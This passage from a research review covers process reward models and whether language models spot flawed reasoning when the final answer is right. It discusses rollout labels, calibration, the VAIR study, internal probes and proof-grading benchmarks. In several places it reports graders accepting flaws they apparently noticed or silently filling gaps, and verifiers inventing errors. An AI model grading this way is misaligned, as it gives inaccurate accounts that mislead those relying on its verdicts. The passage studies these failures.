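Suppose one of eight solutions is a false positive, meaning it reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning, and the other seven reach wrong answers. A PRM that predicts success will choose the false positive. A PRM that scores only the validity of the reasoning will give all eight a low score and may choose any of them. Best-of-eight evaluation therefore penalizes a PRM for rejecting false positives.

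This penalty would affect a perfect judge of validity only when none of the eight solutions was valid, because a valid solution always has the right answer. But that may be common on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues had annotators check a sample of solutions with right answers, written by the same model as the eight candidates. The share with flawed reasoning rose with difficulty, as in the studies of false positives described earlier.

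They also tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions with a right answer and a flawed step. This comes close to the test that matters for reasoning confidence, since it holds the correctness of the answer fixed. Pooling the four sets of problems gives these rates:

| PRM | Found the wrong step in false positive solutions | Wrongly flagged flawless solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels | 4% | 3–6% |
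| Trained on human labels | 33% | 5–14% |
| Qwen's final 7-billion-parameter PRM | 56% | 4–17% |
| Qwen's final 72-billion-parameter PRM | 66% | 2–21% |

The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels found the wrong step in false positive solutions about as rarely as it flagged a flawless solution by mistake. The other three clearly did better. The comparison is imperfect because the flawed and flawless solutions mostly answer different questions, so a PRM might partly be reacting to the difficulty of the question. But finding the exact wrong step is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so the first column probably understates how often the PRMs gave a flawed solution a low score somewhere.

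Zhang and colleagues found another sign that some PRMs mainly judge the answer. With four of the published PRMs they examined, more than 40% of solutions got their lowest score on the final step. The final step usually contains the answer, and researchers often rate a whole solution by its lowest score, so the ratings of these solutions depended on the answer. A perfect predictor of success would also score the final step lowest whenever the answer was wrong, because its score would drop to zero once the answer appeared.

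This pattern is weaker evidence than the detection rates. Uesato and colleagues collected human labels for whether *all* the steps so far were correct, and the probability of that cannot rise as a solution goes on. A PRM that estimated this probability perfectly would also put its lowest score on the final step, even if it gave no special weight to the answer.

The meaning of the scores also determines how to combine them. If a three-step solution has scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, and each is the chance that a step is correct given the earlier ones, the chance that all three are correct is 0.8³, or about 0.51. But if each score is the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, multiplying them makes no sense, because the last score, 0.8, already takes the whole solution into account. Zhang and colleagues confirmed in experiments that PRMs trained on rollouts chose better answers when solutions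 were ranked by their last score, while those trained on human or model judgements did better with the product or the minimum.

### Filtering and correcting rollout labels

The team addressed this with *consensus filtering*. They had a 72-billion-parameter language model check every step, and kept a solution for training only if the model and the rollouts placed the first error at the same step. In a trial on the 860,000 solutions, this kept about 40%. A PRM trained on those solutions was much better at finding errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the model's labels.

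Consensus filtering would probably remove the pencil solution, because the rollouts label its first step correct and a competent judge would label it wrong. The remaining labels are closer to measuring step correctness, though the filter won't catch mistakes that the judge and the completer share.

The final PRMs used about 1.5 million filtered samples. The smaller one reached an F1 of 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% at best-of-eight, and the larger one reached 78.3 and 69.3%, so a PRM can improve on both tests at once. On ProcessBench, both were still well behind o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model, which scored 87.9 when simply asked to find the error.

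Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, tried to repair the labels without help from a much larger model. They compared rollout labels with the human ones in ProcessBench. On problems that the completer could rarely solve, the rollout labels tended to place the first error too early, because the completer failed even after correct steps. On problems that a strong completer usually solved, its rollout labels also placed many errors too late, because it corrected the first mistakes.

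Their correction divides a step's success rate by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. If the completer solves a problem 40% of the time from scratch and 30% of the time after a certain step, the step gets 0.75 instead of 0.3. This stops the label from penalizing a step just because the problem is hard. But it doesn't help with errors that the completer repairs. If the completer solves the pencil problem seven times out of eight both from scratch and after the wrong product, the corrected label is 1.

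Ding and colleagues also softened the labels of steps just before the apparent error, since the real one is often a step or two earlier. With both changes and 197,000 samples, their PRM reached an F1 of 59.1, slightly above the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels. But the improvement came from the two easier sets of problems. On the two hardest, it marked only 48% and 53% of the flawless solutions as correct, against 87% and 86% for the PRM trained on human labels.

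Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, argue that whether a step is correct shouldn't depend on which model (the "completer") continues from it. They labelled steps from PRM800K using seven completers, and the hard labels matched the human labels only 61% to 67% of the time. Larger completers were no better. One with 32 billion parameters matched on 63% of steps, and one with 1.5 billion on about 66%.

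In their main correction, a language model checks whether each successful rollout explicitly corrects the step in question. If it does, the rollout counts as a failure. In the pencil example, all seven successes would become failures and the wrong product would get a label of 0. The check could miss a completer that silently used 180 in place of 170.

After this correction, the labels matched human ones 67% to 71% of the time. The gain was modest, but the F1 of a PRM trained on them rose from 30.4 to 44.3. Xie and colleagues then retrained the PRM several times, each time replacing labels that differed sharply from the PRM's own scores, and its F1 reached 57.4.

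In one of their examples, a solution factorises 10101 as 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on ordinary rollout labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. The score was 42.6 after the correction and 35.8 after the retraining.

### Training without labels

In May 2026, Gadetsky and colleagues proposed a method that uses neither human labels nor known answers. It starts from the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to a plus or minus sign placed after each step. To score the hypothesis that the first error is at step 3, they add the logarithms of the model's probabilities for a plus after step 1, a plus after step 2 and a minus after step 3. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score corresponds to a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. To score the hypothesis that there is no error, they use the probabilities of a plus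 after every step.

They improved these judgements by scoring several solutions together in one prompt, so the model could use earlier ones as examples. They then trained a PRM to favour the hypotheses with the highest joint scores. The PRM's F1 on ProcessBench ranged from 58.3 on GSM8K to 39.8 on Omni-MATH. On each set, it scored 8 to 14 points higher than the same language model did when judging solutions one at a time. Its average of about 48 was higher than the Qwen team got from 860,000 rollout-labelled samples, but lower than that team got from human labels.

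This PRM has never seen an answer key, but it is clearly connected to reasoning confidence because the probability it gives to "no error" is the product of its probabilities that each step is correct given the earlier ones. Its training also shows that an ordinary language model already has some information about which steps are correct. The model may get part of this information by solving the problem itself and comparing results, so the PRM's scores could still depend partly on whether a solution seems to be heading for the right answer.

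### Two kinds of calibration

A PRM's score can be well calibrated as the probability that a solution will succeed or as the probability that a step is correct, but generally not as both. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) uses the first meaning, defining the true value of a partial solution as the probability that a given language model, continuing from it, will reach the correct answer. The paper estimates this probability with rollouts and compares it with the scores of Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM.

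The scores were far too high, especially for weak models and hard problems. The calibration error was 0.508 for one small reasoning model on AIME competition problems. Park and colleagues reduced it to 0.069 by retraining the PRM's output layer on rollouts to predict a range of likely success rates.

They describe the original PRM as overestimating success, which it does if its scores are read as forecasts. But Zhang and colleagues trained it to judge whether steps are correct. Llama-3.2-1B, one of the weakest models in the study, solves about 0.4% of the AIME problems. If it begins one of them with a correct step, a score near 1 is right for that step, though far too high as a forecast that the model will solve the problem. The PRM's input also doesn't identify the model that will continue the solution, as Park and colleagues point out, so no single score could be an accurate forecast for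 every model. A large calibration error of this kind doesn't show that the PRM is a poor judge of reasoning.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, calibrated the probability that a step is correct rather than the probability of eventual success. Their company, FuturixAI, built a 26-billion-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions with a probability for each option. They showed it the 3,400 ProcessBench solutions up to a given step and asked whether that step was correct. Over 16,548 human-labelled steps, its AUROC was 0.972. Adjusting its probabilities using 100 labelled solutions reduced its calibration error from 0.073 to 0.011.

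After a small adjustment using the same 100 solutions, Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM had an AUROC of 0.954 and a calibration error of 0.012 against human judgements of steps, which means its probabilities were accurate to within about a percentage point on average. Park and colleagues found the same PRM to be badly calibrated as a forecast of success.

A low calibration error alone doesn't show much, since even a constant score can have one. The AUROC is more informative, but it pools steps from solutions with right and wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how well the model would do on false positive solutions alone.

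Good calibration for single steps also doesn't guarantee good calibration for a whole solution. Suppose each step of a 30-step argument has a 99% chance of being correct if the earlier steps are correct, and a PRM gives each step a score of 98%. Each score is off by only one percentage point, but the argument has a 74% chance of being entirely correct, and multiplying the scores gives 55%. To get reasoning confidence from step scores, a developer would need to check the calibration of the multiplied score as well.

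### When success is the better target

Many users of PRMs want correct answers, and for them the chance of success may be the right thing to measure. Wang, Li and colleagues defend their definition by arguing that the purpose of reasoning is to reach a well-founded result. Their PRM helped find correct answers. When it chose among 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, one model's accuracy was 47.0%, compared with 45.3% with an outcome reward model and 45.4% with a majority vote. But rollouts check only whether a result is correct, and a correct result may not be well founded.

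Success scores are particularly useful in search, where a program extends several partial solutions and must choose which to keep. Expanding (*x* + 1)²⁰ by multiplying out one bracket at a time is a valid way to start a problem, but a small model will probably make a mistake before the end. A success score would therefore favour a clever shortcut over this start, even though a correctness score would rate them equally.

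They also help decide how many attempts to make. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is log(0.01)/log(1 − *p*), rounded up. That is 7 attempts if *p* is 0.5 and 44 if *p* is 0.1. Park and colleagues used their calibrated scores this way, with a limit of 64 attempts per problem. On the 500 MATH problems, one 7-billion-parameter model made about 15 attempts per problem on average, and its accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 85.4% when it always made 64. With the uncalibrated scores, the same rule stopped after about one attempt and accuracy fell to 79.9%. A perfect judge of whether steps are correct would not help here, because it doesn't measure how likely the model is to reach a correct answer.

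Another use is credit assignment, or working out which steps were responsible for a result. If the chance of success is 60% before a step and 10% after it, that step made the solution likely to fail. Agnihotri and Kapoor used this idea to check their own judge model. They took 800 wrong solutions by a small model and had the small model try again from just before and just after the step that the judge had flagged as the first error. It succeeded 13.3% of the time from before the step and 6.9% from after it. When they chose a step at random instead, the success rate was about the same before and after it.

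Comparing success rates before and after a step gives better evidence of an error than a single success rate, because the problem's difficulty affects both rates. But the comparison still measures how much the step lowers the chance of success, and some errors barely lower it. If the completer always solves the pencil problem from scratch, the wrong product lowers its success rate from 100% to about 88%. That drop is hard to distinguish from chance with only eight rollouts. A teacher marking the solution can't ignore such an error, but a search program safely can, because the model will usually fix it.

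## Can models spot bad reasoning when the answer is right?

A process reward model scores the steps of a solution, but any language model can grade a solution when prompted. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" among the biases of models used as judges. A judge with this bias ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at the result. The paper's example is an argument that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because 3.8 has fewer digits. The conclusion is true, but the same reasoning would also imply that 3.1 is greater than 3.82, which is false.

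Measuring how often models miss such flaws requires many false positive solutions. For *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) made 1,001 of them, mostly by adding reasoning errors to correct solutions to school mathematics problems. They call the collection VAIR, for "valid answer, invalid reasoning".

### Four ways to spoil a solution

| Flaw | Solutions | How the researchers made it | Example |
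|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 258 | Deleted a fact from the question and kept the solution | The question doesn't give the size of a class, but the solution starts from 24 students |
| Shuffled steps | 259 | Put the steps in random order | A solution about a 52-hour show starts by adding 22 hours and 11 hours, and works out those two numbers afterwards |
| Missing step | 228 | Removed a step that the solution needs | A cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution finds that 40 miles remain after the first stop, then says the stops are 25 miles apart |
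| Circular reasoning | 256 | Had Gemini 3 Flash write a solution that only asserts the answer | A collection of 60 vehicles has twice as many cars as trucks. The solution says there must be 20 trucks because 20 is the number that fits |

The missing-premise example comes from the instructions to graders, and the others come from VAIR itself. Sun and colleagues checked all the solutions by hand.

They also prepared two control sets of 861 solutions each. One contains the original solutions, with valid reasoning and right answers. The other contains solutions with mistakes and wrong answers, which Gemini 3 Flash wrote for the same problems.

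Graders gave each solution from 0 to 3 points, with 3 meaning no flaws. Their instructions included six graded examples, one of which gave only 1 point to a solution with its steps out of order. Sun and colleagues counted a grade as correct if a sound solution got 3 or a flawed one got anything less. A flawed solution's grade could therefore count as correct even if the grader took off a point for the wrong reason.

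This comes close to the test described at the start, because sound and flawed solutions reach the same right answer, usually to the same question. In the missing-premise cases, the same solution is paired with a changed question.

### How models and people did

Sun and colleagues tested nine models. All of them solved at least 94.7% of the problems, gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions, and marked down at least 97.4% of the solutions with wrong answers. They did much worse on the flawed solutions with right answers.

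| Grader | Share of VAIR solutions marked down |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 25.2% |
| GPT 5 | 51.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 53.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.4% |

Claude Fable 5 was the best of the nine models. When models marked a VAIR solution down, they usually gave it a score of 0 or 1, so they rarely treated the flaw as minor.

For a yes-or-no verdict, AUROC is the average of the share of flawed solutions marked down and the share of sound solutions given full marks. When the flawed solutions all have wrong answers, every model scores about 0.94 or more. When they all have right answers, o1 scores about 0.6, GPT 5 between 0.71 and 0.74, and Claude Fable 5 at least 0.87. A test that used only flawed solutions with wrong answers would have made o1 look like an excellent judge of reasoning.

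The models gave grades rather than probabilities, so these results don't measure calibration. A model that gives a solution 3 points might put the chance that the reasoning is valid at only 60%.

Sun and colleagues gave a smaller version of the test to 195 American adults recruited online. Each person solved three grade-school problems and graded nine solutions, using the same instructions as the models. They solved 80.8% of the problems and marked down 74.5% of the flawed solutions with right answers, a gap of about 6 percentage points. The gap was at least 11 points for Claude Fable 5 and at least 69 for o1. People also spent less time grading than solving, while the models wrote more when grading VAIR solutions than when solving.

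The gap for people is small partly because they often failed to solve the problems. They also gave less than full marks to 17% of the sound solutions, so some of their success with flawed ones may have come from marking strictly in general. Their AUROC on right answers works out at 0.79, higher than GPT 5's and lower than Claude Fable 5's. Even this comparison gives people an advantage, because the models' scores include harder problems from the MATH set, on which the models did worse.

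### Process reward models on the same test

Process reward models did no better than the newer general models. Sun and colleagues tested three of them, along with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each possible grade. These models marked down 41.6% to 67.8% of the VAIR solutions. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM marked down the most and accepted 79.3% of the sound solutions, giving it an AUROC of about 0.74.

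This PRM reads a solution in order and scores each step without access to later ones. Averaged across solutions with wrong answers, its lowest score so far fell below 0.5 before the halfway point. The final answer had usually not appeared by then, so something else must have lowered the scores.

It probably found a mistake in a step, because Gemini 3 Flash was instructed to put errors such as bad arithmetic or a wrong formula into the solutions with wrong answers. In VAIR, most steps in a shuffled or shortened solution are true. The two sets therefore differ in the kind of flaw as well as in the answer, so either difference could explain the drop in performance between them.

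Sun and colleagues also ruled out writing style as an explanation. They had Gemini 3 Flash write 240 new wrong solutions in the style of the originals, and five models still marked down between 89% and nearly 100% of them. But the new solutions contained the same kinds of mistake as before.

Sun and colleagues guess that the PRMs may give too little weight to whether a step follows from earlier ones, and that their training labels may come from rollouts in which a strong model recovered from a flawed step, a problem described above.

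### What the graders wrote

Sun and colleagues think the general models suffer from an *answer confirmation bias*, in which a model works out the answer, sees that the solution reaches the same one, and becomes too ready to accept its reasoning. The researchers looked for evidence in three places, starting with the reasoning that models wrote while grading.

Another model, Claude Haiku 5.5, classified each piece of reasoning in two ways. One label recorded whether the grader solved the problem for itself or followed the solution line by line. The other recorded whether the grader missed the flaw ("blind endorsement"), noticed something odd but explained it away ("forced rationalization"), or identified the flaw and penalized it ("strict rejection").

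DeepSeek R1 explained away a flaw when grading the cycling problem. It detected that the solution never subtracted the 15 miles, but inferred that the student had done so mentally and gave full marks. Across the VAIR solutions, graders often solved the problem themselves and then missed or excused the flaw. They rarely excused flaws in solutions with wrong answers.

These labels are rough. When the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand, they agreed with Claude Haiku 5.5 on how the grader worked in 73% of cases and on how it treated the flaw in 75%. Chance alone would produce about 51% agreement on how the grader worked, given how often each side used the two labels. The instructions to Claude Haiku 5.5 also defined solving the problem independently as including a tendency to gloss over the student's steps, so a grader that solved the problem first and then checked every step carefully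 didn't clearly fit either label.

Some developers don't publish their models' full reasoning, so Claude Haiku 5.5 saw only a summary for those models. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that even full reasoning may not describe the computation behind a verdict, so they also looked inside four open models: gpt-oss-20B and three sizes of Qwen3. These models had the same trouble with VAIR.

### What probes found inside the models

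A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Sun and colleagues recorded each model's activations as it finished reading a solution, before it wrote any evaluation. They trained probes to predict whether the reasoning was valid.

One study began with solutions that the model went on to judge correctly. A probe on gpt-oss-20B was right about 89% of the time on new solutions of this kind, but less than half the time on flawed solutions that had fooled the model.

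This evidence is weaker than it looks because, in the training examples, the model had accepted every sound solution and rejected every flawed one. The probe could have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of whether the reasoning was valid. It would then fail on flawed solutions that the model accepts.

Sun and colleagues also trained a probe on examples that included the fooled cases. For gpt-oss-20B, the probe still performed near chance on these cases, and they conclude that a linear probe can't use the model's activations to tell these cases from sound solutions.

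Their breakdown by type of flaw is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. A probe trained on all the groups correctly classified 84% of the shuffled solutions, although gpt-oss-20B had rejected only 23% of them. If the two figures describe the same solutions, the probe must have correctly classified at least 79% of the shuffled solutions the model accepted. Sun and colleagues take this breakdown as a sign that the model detects shuffling internally but accepts the solution anyway.

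The probe might have detected something simpler than invalid reasoning. The shuffled solution about the 52-hour show ends by calculating Wednesday's viewing time and then gives the answer for Friday. A probe could learn that sound solutions rarely end this way, even if nothing in the model represents the reasoning as invalid.

The researchers trained probes at ten points in the grader's written reasoning. For solutions that fooled gpt-oss-20B, the probes' estimated probability that the solution's reasoning was valid began near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. The researchers interpret this rise as the correct answer gradually outweighing the flaw as the model reasons. These probes were also trained only on solutions the grader judged correctly, so the rise may show the model settling on its verdict.

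### Changing the answer inside the model

The third analysis tested whether the answer affects the verdict. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a model had wrongly accepted and added 1 to the answer, changing 19 to 20, for example. They ran the model on the altered solution and saved its activations at the answer. Then they ran it on the original solution and replaced the activations there with the saved ones. The text still contained 19, but the model processed the answer as if it were 20.

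| Model | Verdicts that changed after replacing activations at all layers | After replacing them at one layer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The single layer is the one where the probe was most accurate. Editing the answer in the text changed between 50.5% and 87.3% of verdicts.

This is good evidence that the verdicts depend on the answer, but a perfect grader's verdict would also depend on it. Changing 19 to 20 makes the solution wrong, so a model can reject it without noticing any flaw in the reasoning. In one published example, gpt-oss-20B accepted a circular solution that gave the right expression for an algebra problem. After the replacement, the model rejected the solution because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and didn't mention the circularity. The researchers labelled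 this response "strict rejection", so the increase in strict rejections after the replacement doesn't show that models became better at finding flaws in reasoning.

In another example, the replacement changed a correct 9 hours to 10, and the model still wrote that the answer was correct.

A researcher could test whether a right answer makes models miss flaws by deleting the answer and asking only about the steps. If models then found more of the missing premises and circular arguments, this would support confirmation bias as the explanation. If they found just as few, it would mean they overlook or tolerate these flaws regardless of the answer.

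### Whether the flaws are really flaws

A solution that adds 22 and 11 before deriving either number is flawed under the definition of valid reasoning used here. But a reader can reorder the steps in a few seconds to get a complete solution. GPT-5.4 called the order "not ideal" and gave the solution full marks.

Other researchers might agree with GPT-5.4. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instructs models not to penalize a proof solely because it reorders steps. The instruction appears in a passage about alternative approaches, so it may not apply to a random shuffle. But GPT-5.4 had been told explicitly to mark down solutions with scrambled steps, so its mistake was more a failure to apply the marking scheme than a failure to see what was wrong.

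Missing steps are just as debatable. Every solution leaves something out, and one that goes straight from 40 miles to 25 skips only a single subtraction. The human graders were close to chance on these cases, which suggests that many people either didn't notice the gaps or didn't mind them. A grader's low score here may partly reflect disagreement with the researchers about which steps are necessary.

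Even some of the circular solutions are arguable. In the one about the trucks, the student says that 20 is the only whole number that makes 60 when added to its double. GPT 6 Astra turned this into an equation and gave full marks, which Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled forced rationalization because the student never wrote an equation. The student doesn't explain how to find 20, but the claim is true and easy to check.

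Most models still did well on circular reasoning. Gpt-oss-20B rejected 94% of the circular solutions, compared with 41% of those with a missing step and 23% of the shuffled ones. The overall VAIR scores are therefore low largely because of flaws that some teachers would forgive. Missing premises are harder to defend, since the solution uses a fact that the question doesn't contain. The three open models for which Sun and colleagues report a breakdown accepted 27% to 37% of solutions with this flaw.

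Sun and colleagues suggest that models grade this way because of outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for a correct final answer regardless of the steps, but they say they didn't test this. A direct test would compare the same model's grading before and after such training. Newer models do much better than o1, and they suspect that some developers have already found ways to improve grading.

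### Proofs of true statements

Proofs offer a more natural test than deliberately damaged solutions. The statement to prove is usually true and appears in the question, so a grader learns little by checking the conclusion. The errors also come from models' own attempts at the problem.

Models that can write proofs can't always grade them reliably. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) but was only 50% accurate when grading IMO proofs.

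More recent graders do better, especially with a correct solution to compare against. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, gave five models a reference solution and asked them to grade 200 olympiad proofs that human experts had already marked. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the humans' pass-or-fail verdict on 85.5% of the proofs, and the other models ranged from 79.5% to 87.5%. However, the humans had failed most of the proofs, so a judge that failed every one would have matched them 71.5% of the time.

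Grayzel also tried accepting a proof only if three cheaper models all passed it. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, human graders had failed about one in seven of those accepted this way. The rule also rejected 22% of the proofs that humans had passed.

Without a reference solution, a grader has to judge the argument on its merits. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models this way on three collections of olympiad-level proofs. Each model's score was the average of its accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones, which again equals the AUROC of a yes-or-no verdict. Scores ranged from 76.6% for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

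Models missed errors in two ways. Sometimes the grader paraphrased the flawed step and approved it. In other cases it invented the missing justification and passed the proof without mentioning the gap. The second pattern resembles what DeepSeek R1 did with the cycling problem, but here it occurred without a final number to prompt it. A model that is good at mathematics may fill gaps as it reads, just as the models described earlier repaired flawed proofs while translating them into Lean.

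Naik and colleagues showed that instructions strongly affect how models grade proofs. One prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking almost stopped models from accepting flawed proofs, but it also made them reject many correct ones. It lowered GPT-5.2's average accuracy by 27 points.

The researchers then had an AI agent search for prompts that would get gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, to find the right error in each of 140 flawed proofs. For all but three of the proofs, at least one prompt in a set of 12 worked. The best single prompt worked for 108. Another model had identified the errors in advance using the correct solutions, and the researchers checked only 15 of those annotations by hand.

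One of the most effective prompts used the model's habit of filling gaps by having it repair the proof, then mark the proof as incorrect if the repair was more than trivial. The model could evidently identify what was missing, but it didn't always report the gap when simply asked to grade the proof.

Individually, these 12 prompts rejected up to 37% of correct proofs, so rejecting a proof whenever any one of them did would discard too many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues instead called the same model 12 times per proof, using eight different prompts, and accepted the proof if at least eight calls approved it. This raised the small Qwen model's average accuracy on one collection from 75.5% to 85.2%.

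### Finding the right error

Recognizing that a solution is incorrect is easier than grading it precisely or locating the mistake. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested grading in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They wrote 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors that should each lower the score by a set number of points out of 7.

The agreement scores are weighted kappas, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more heavily. Two human experts reached 0.76. Every model stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best model reached 0.53 without them. In one comparison of four models using the standard prompt, three graded 1.4 to 2.2 points too high on average.

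Ospanov and colleagues improved some models' grading by having them argue for every possible grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly rate how fair those arguments were. Agreement for Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Defending a low grade may make a model look for errors it would otherwise miss, but the method also used more computation than grading each solution once. The test included only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between models mean little.

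Barkallah and colleagues tested whether models could locate an error. Their method has a model rewrite a proof as a series of small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. In an example from the 2024 IMO, a proof had shown that a set couldn't contain both a number and its negative. A later module wrongly concluded from this that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, and the checker caught the error.

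On 200 competition proofs, the modular method and ordinary grading both found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight attempts with GPT-5.4 mini, but the modular method raised fewer false alarms. Its advantage was larger on 100 research papers with errors that their authors had later corrected, where it also found more of the errors. Research papers are longer, and a model checking one module doesn't have to keep track of the whole argument. Rewriting the proof can repair or distort it, so the researchers had the model compare the original and rewritten versions and fix any differences.

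### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A grader may reject a flawed proof because of something harmless and miss the error that invalidates it. Kong and colleagues designed AdvancedMathBench to detect this. Its verification test contains 888 proofs that models wrote for undergraduate and doctoral exam problems. Experts marked the first error that invalidated each flawed proof, along with any smaller errors before it.

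One of the proofs is for the claim that a circle has the shortest perimeter of any curve enclosing a given area. It shows that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but not that a shortest curve exists, so the argument fails even though its conclusion is true. An earlier step also mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to fix. A grader that objected only to the signs would be right to reject the proof but would miss the reason it fails.

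Kong and colleagues scored eleven model configurations twice, first on the verdict alone. For the second score, another model compared the grader's explanation with the experts' notes. It agreed with human judges on this task 96.7% of the time.

| Model | Correct proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Score on flawed proofs when explanations count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1 |
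| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0 |

Across all eleven, taking explanations into account lowered the average score on flawed proofs from 57.5 to 45.2. A verifier can therefore correctly reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason.

The drop doesn't directly measure the share of proofs that models rejected for bad reasons, because the second score gives partial credit. A rejection gets three quarters of a point if it finds the main error but misses smaller ones or adds minor false complaints, and half a point if its reasons match the experts' poorly. If poor matches caused the whole drop, models rejected about 25% of the flawed proofs for bad reasons, which would be more than 40% of their correct rejections. The share could be close to zero if the drop came from explanations that were mostly right but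 incomplete.

The strictest graders instead made the mistake of rejecting correct proofs. In the cases that Kong and colleagues analysed, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting rejected 95 correct proofs, and in 94 of them it had penalized something acceptable, such as a conventional omission or a choice of notation. VAIR, by contrast, counts it as a failure when a model accepts reasoning with a missing step. Reasoning is hard to grade partly because the grader has to know how much detail the marking standard requires. AdvancedMathBench is itself strict when it scores explanations, counting a proof with only minor errors as incorrect.

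Kong and colleagues also compared how well models prove and verify, using 31 problems that appeared in both parts of the benchmark. Better provers were usually better at rejecting flawed proofs, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But they also tended to reject more of the correct ones, so proving ability correlated only weakly with how well they verified overall (0.21). On problems this hard, a model may accept a flawed proof because it doesn't understand the mathematics, but that doesn't explain the results on VAIR, where the models could solve nearly every problem.

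Developers have started to check verifiers' explanations during training. DeepSeek did so in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) to stop its verifier from inventing errors. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier in two ways. Its detection of flawed proofs reached 67.3% with rewards only for correct verdicts and 72.1% with rewards for good explanations as well, even when the test scored only the verdict. The comparison used 94 proofs, so the difference could be due to chance.

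## Do models notice errors in their own reasoning?

Models often accept flawed solutions written by people or other models when the final answer is right. When a model writes its own solution, it usually makes its mistakes before it has an answer, so to notice a mistake at that point, it has to judge the reasoning step without relying on the answer.

Early studies suggested that models were bad at noticing errors in their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), Huang and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. Asking them to re-evaluate their answers often made the answers worse. In the same year, Tyen and colleagues tested finding errors separately from fixing them. Their models couldn't find the errors in a piece of reasoning, but could correct them when told which step was wrong.

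Models have since become much better at finding errors in finished solutions. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 solutions from ProcessBench, the human-labelled collection described earlier. It identified the first wrong step in 85 of 100 flawed solutions and passed 97 of 100 sound ones. But it had a reference solution to compare against, and it was checking solutions it had not written. Theron wanted to use it as a judge in studying whether models notice their own mistakes as they make them.

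### Confidence after every step

Theron tested four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters on school mathematics problems from GSM8K and the middle levels of MATH. After each step, the models had to give one percentage for their confidence that the step, taken on its own, was correct, and another, called "on-track", for their confidence that all the steps so far were correct. After the last step, the on-track figure is close to reasoning confidence as defined in this report, although it doesn't explicitly cover missing steps.

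Each model attempted each problem eight times. Theron kept only the problems that a model got right on 15% to 85% of its attempts, which left 3,873 solutions. Claude Opus 5.5 then looked for the first error in each one without seeing the confidence figures. The final data contained 2,017 solutions with an error and 1,821 without.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
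| On-track confidence at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Average on-track confidence in error-free solutions | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| First errors where it fell by 10 points or more | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Matched correct steps where it fell that much | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| AUROC among steps in the same position | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |

The last row compares only steps in the same position, such as third steps with third steps. Once a solution contains an error, every later step counts as off track, so off-track steps tend to come late. Step number alone can therefore predict which steps are off track with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.74. Among steps in the same position, the models' confidence was barely better than guessing. Llama did slightly better than the rest, but its confidence still failed to drop noticeably at more than 91% of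 its errors.

The two percentages were also nearly identical, differing at the first error by less than half a point on average in every model. If Qwen's step percentages were real probabilities, multiplying them would have given an on-track percentage about nine points lower than the one it reported.

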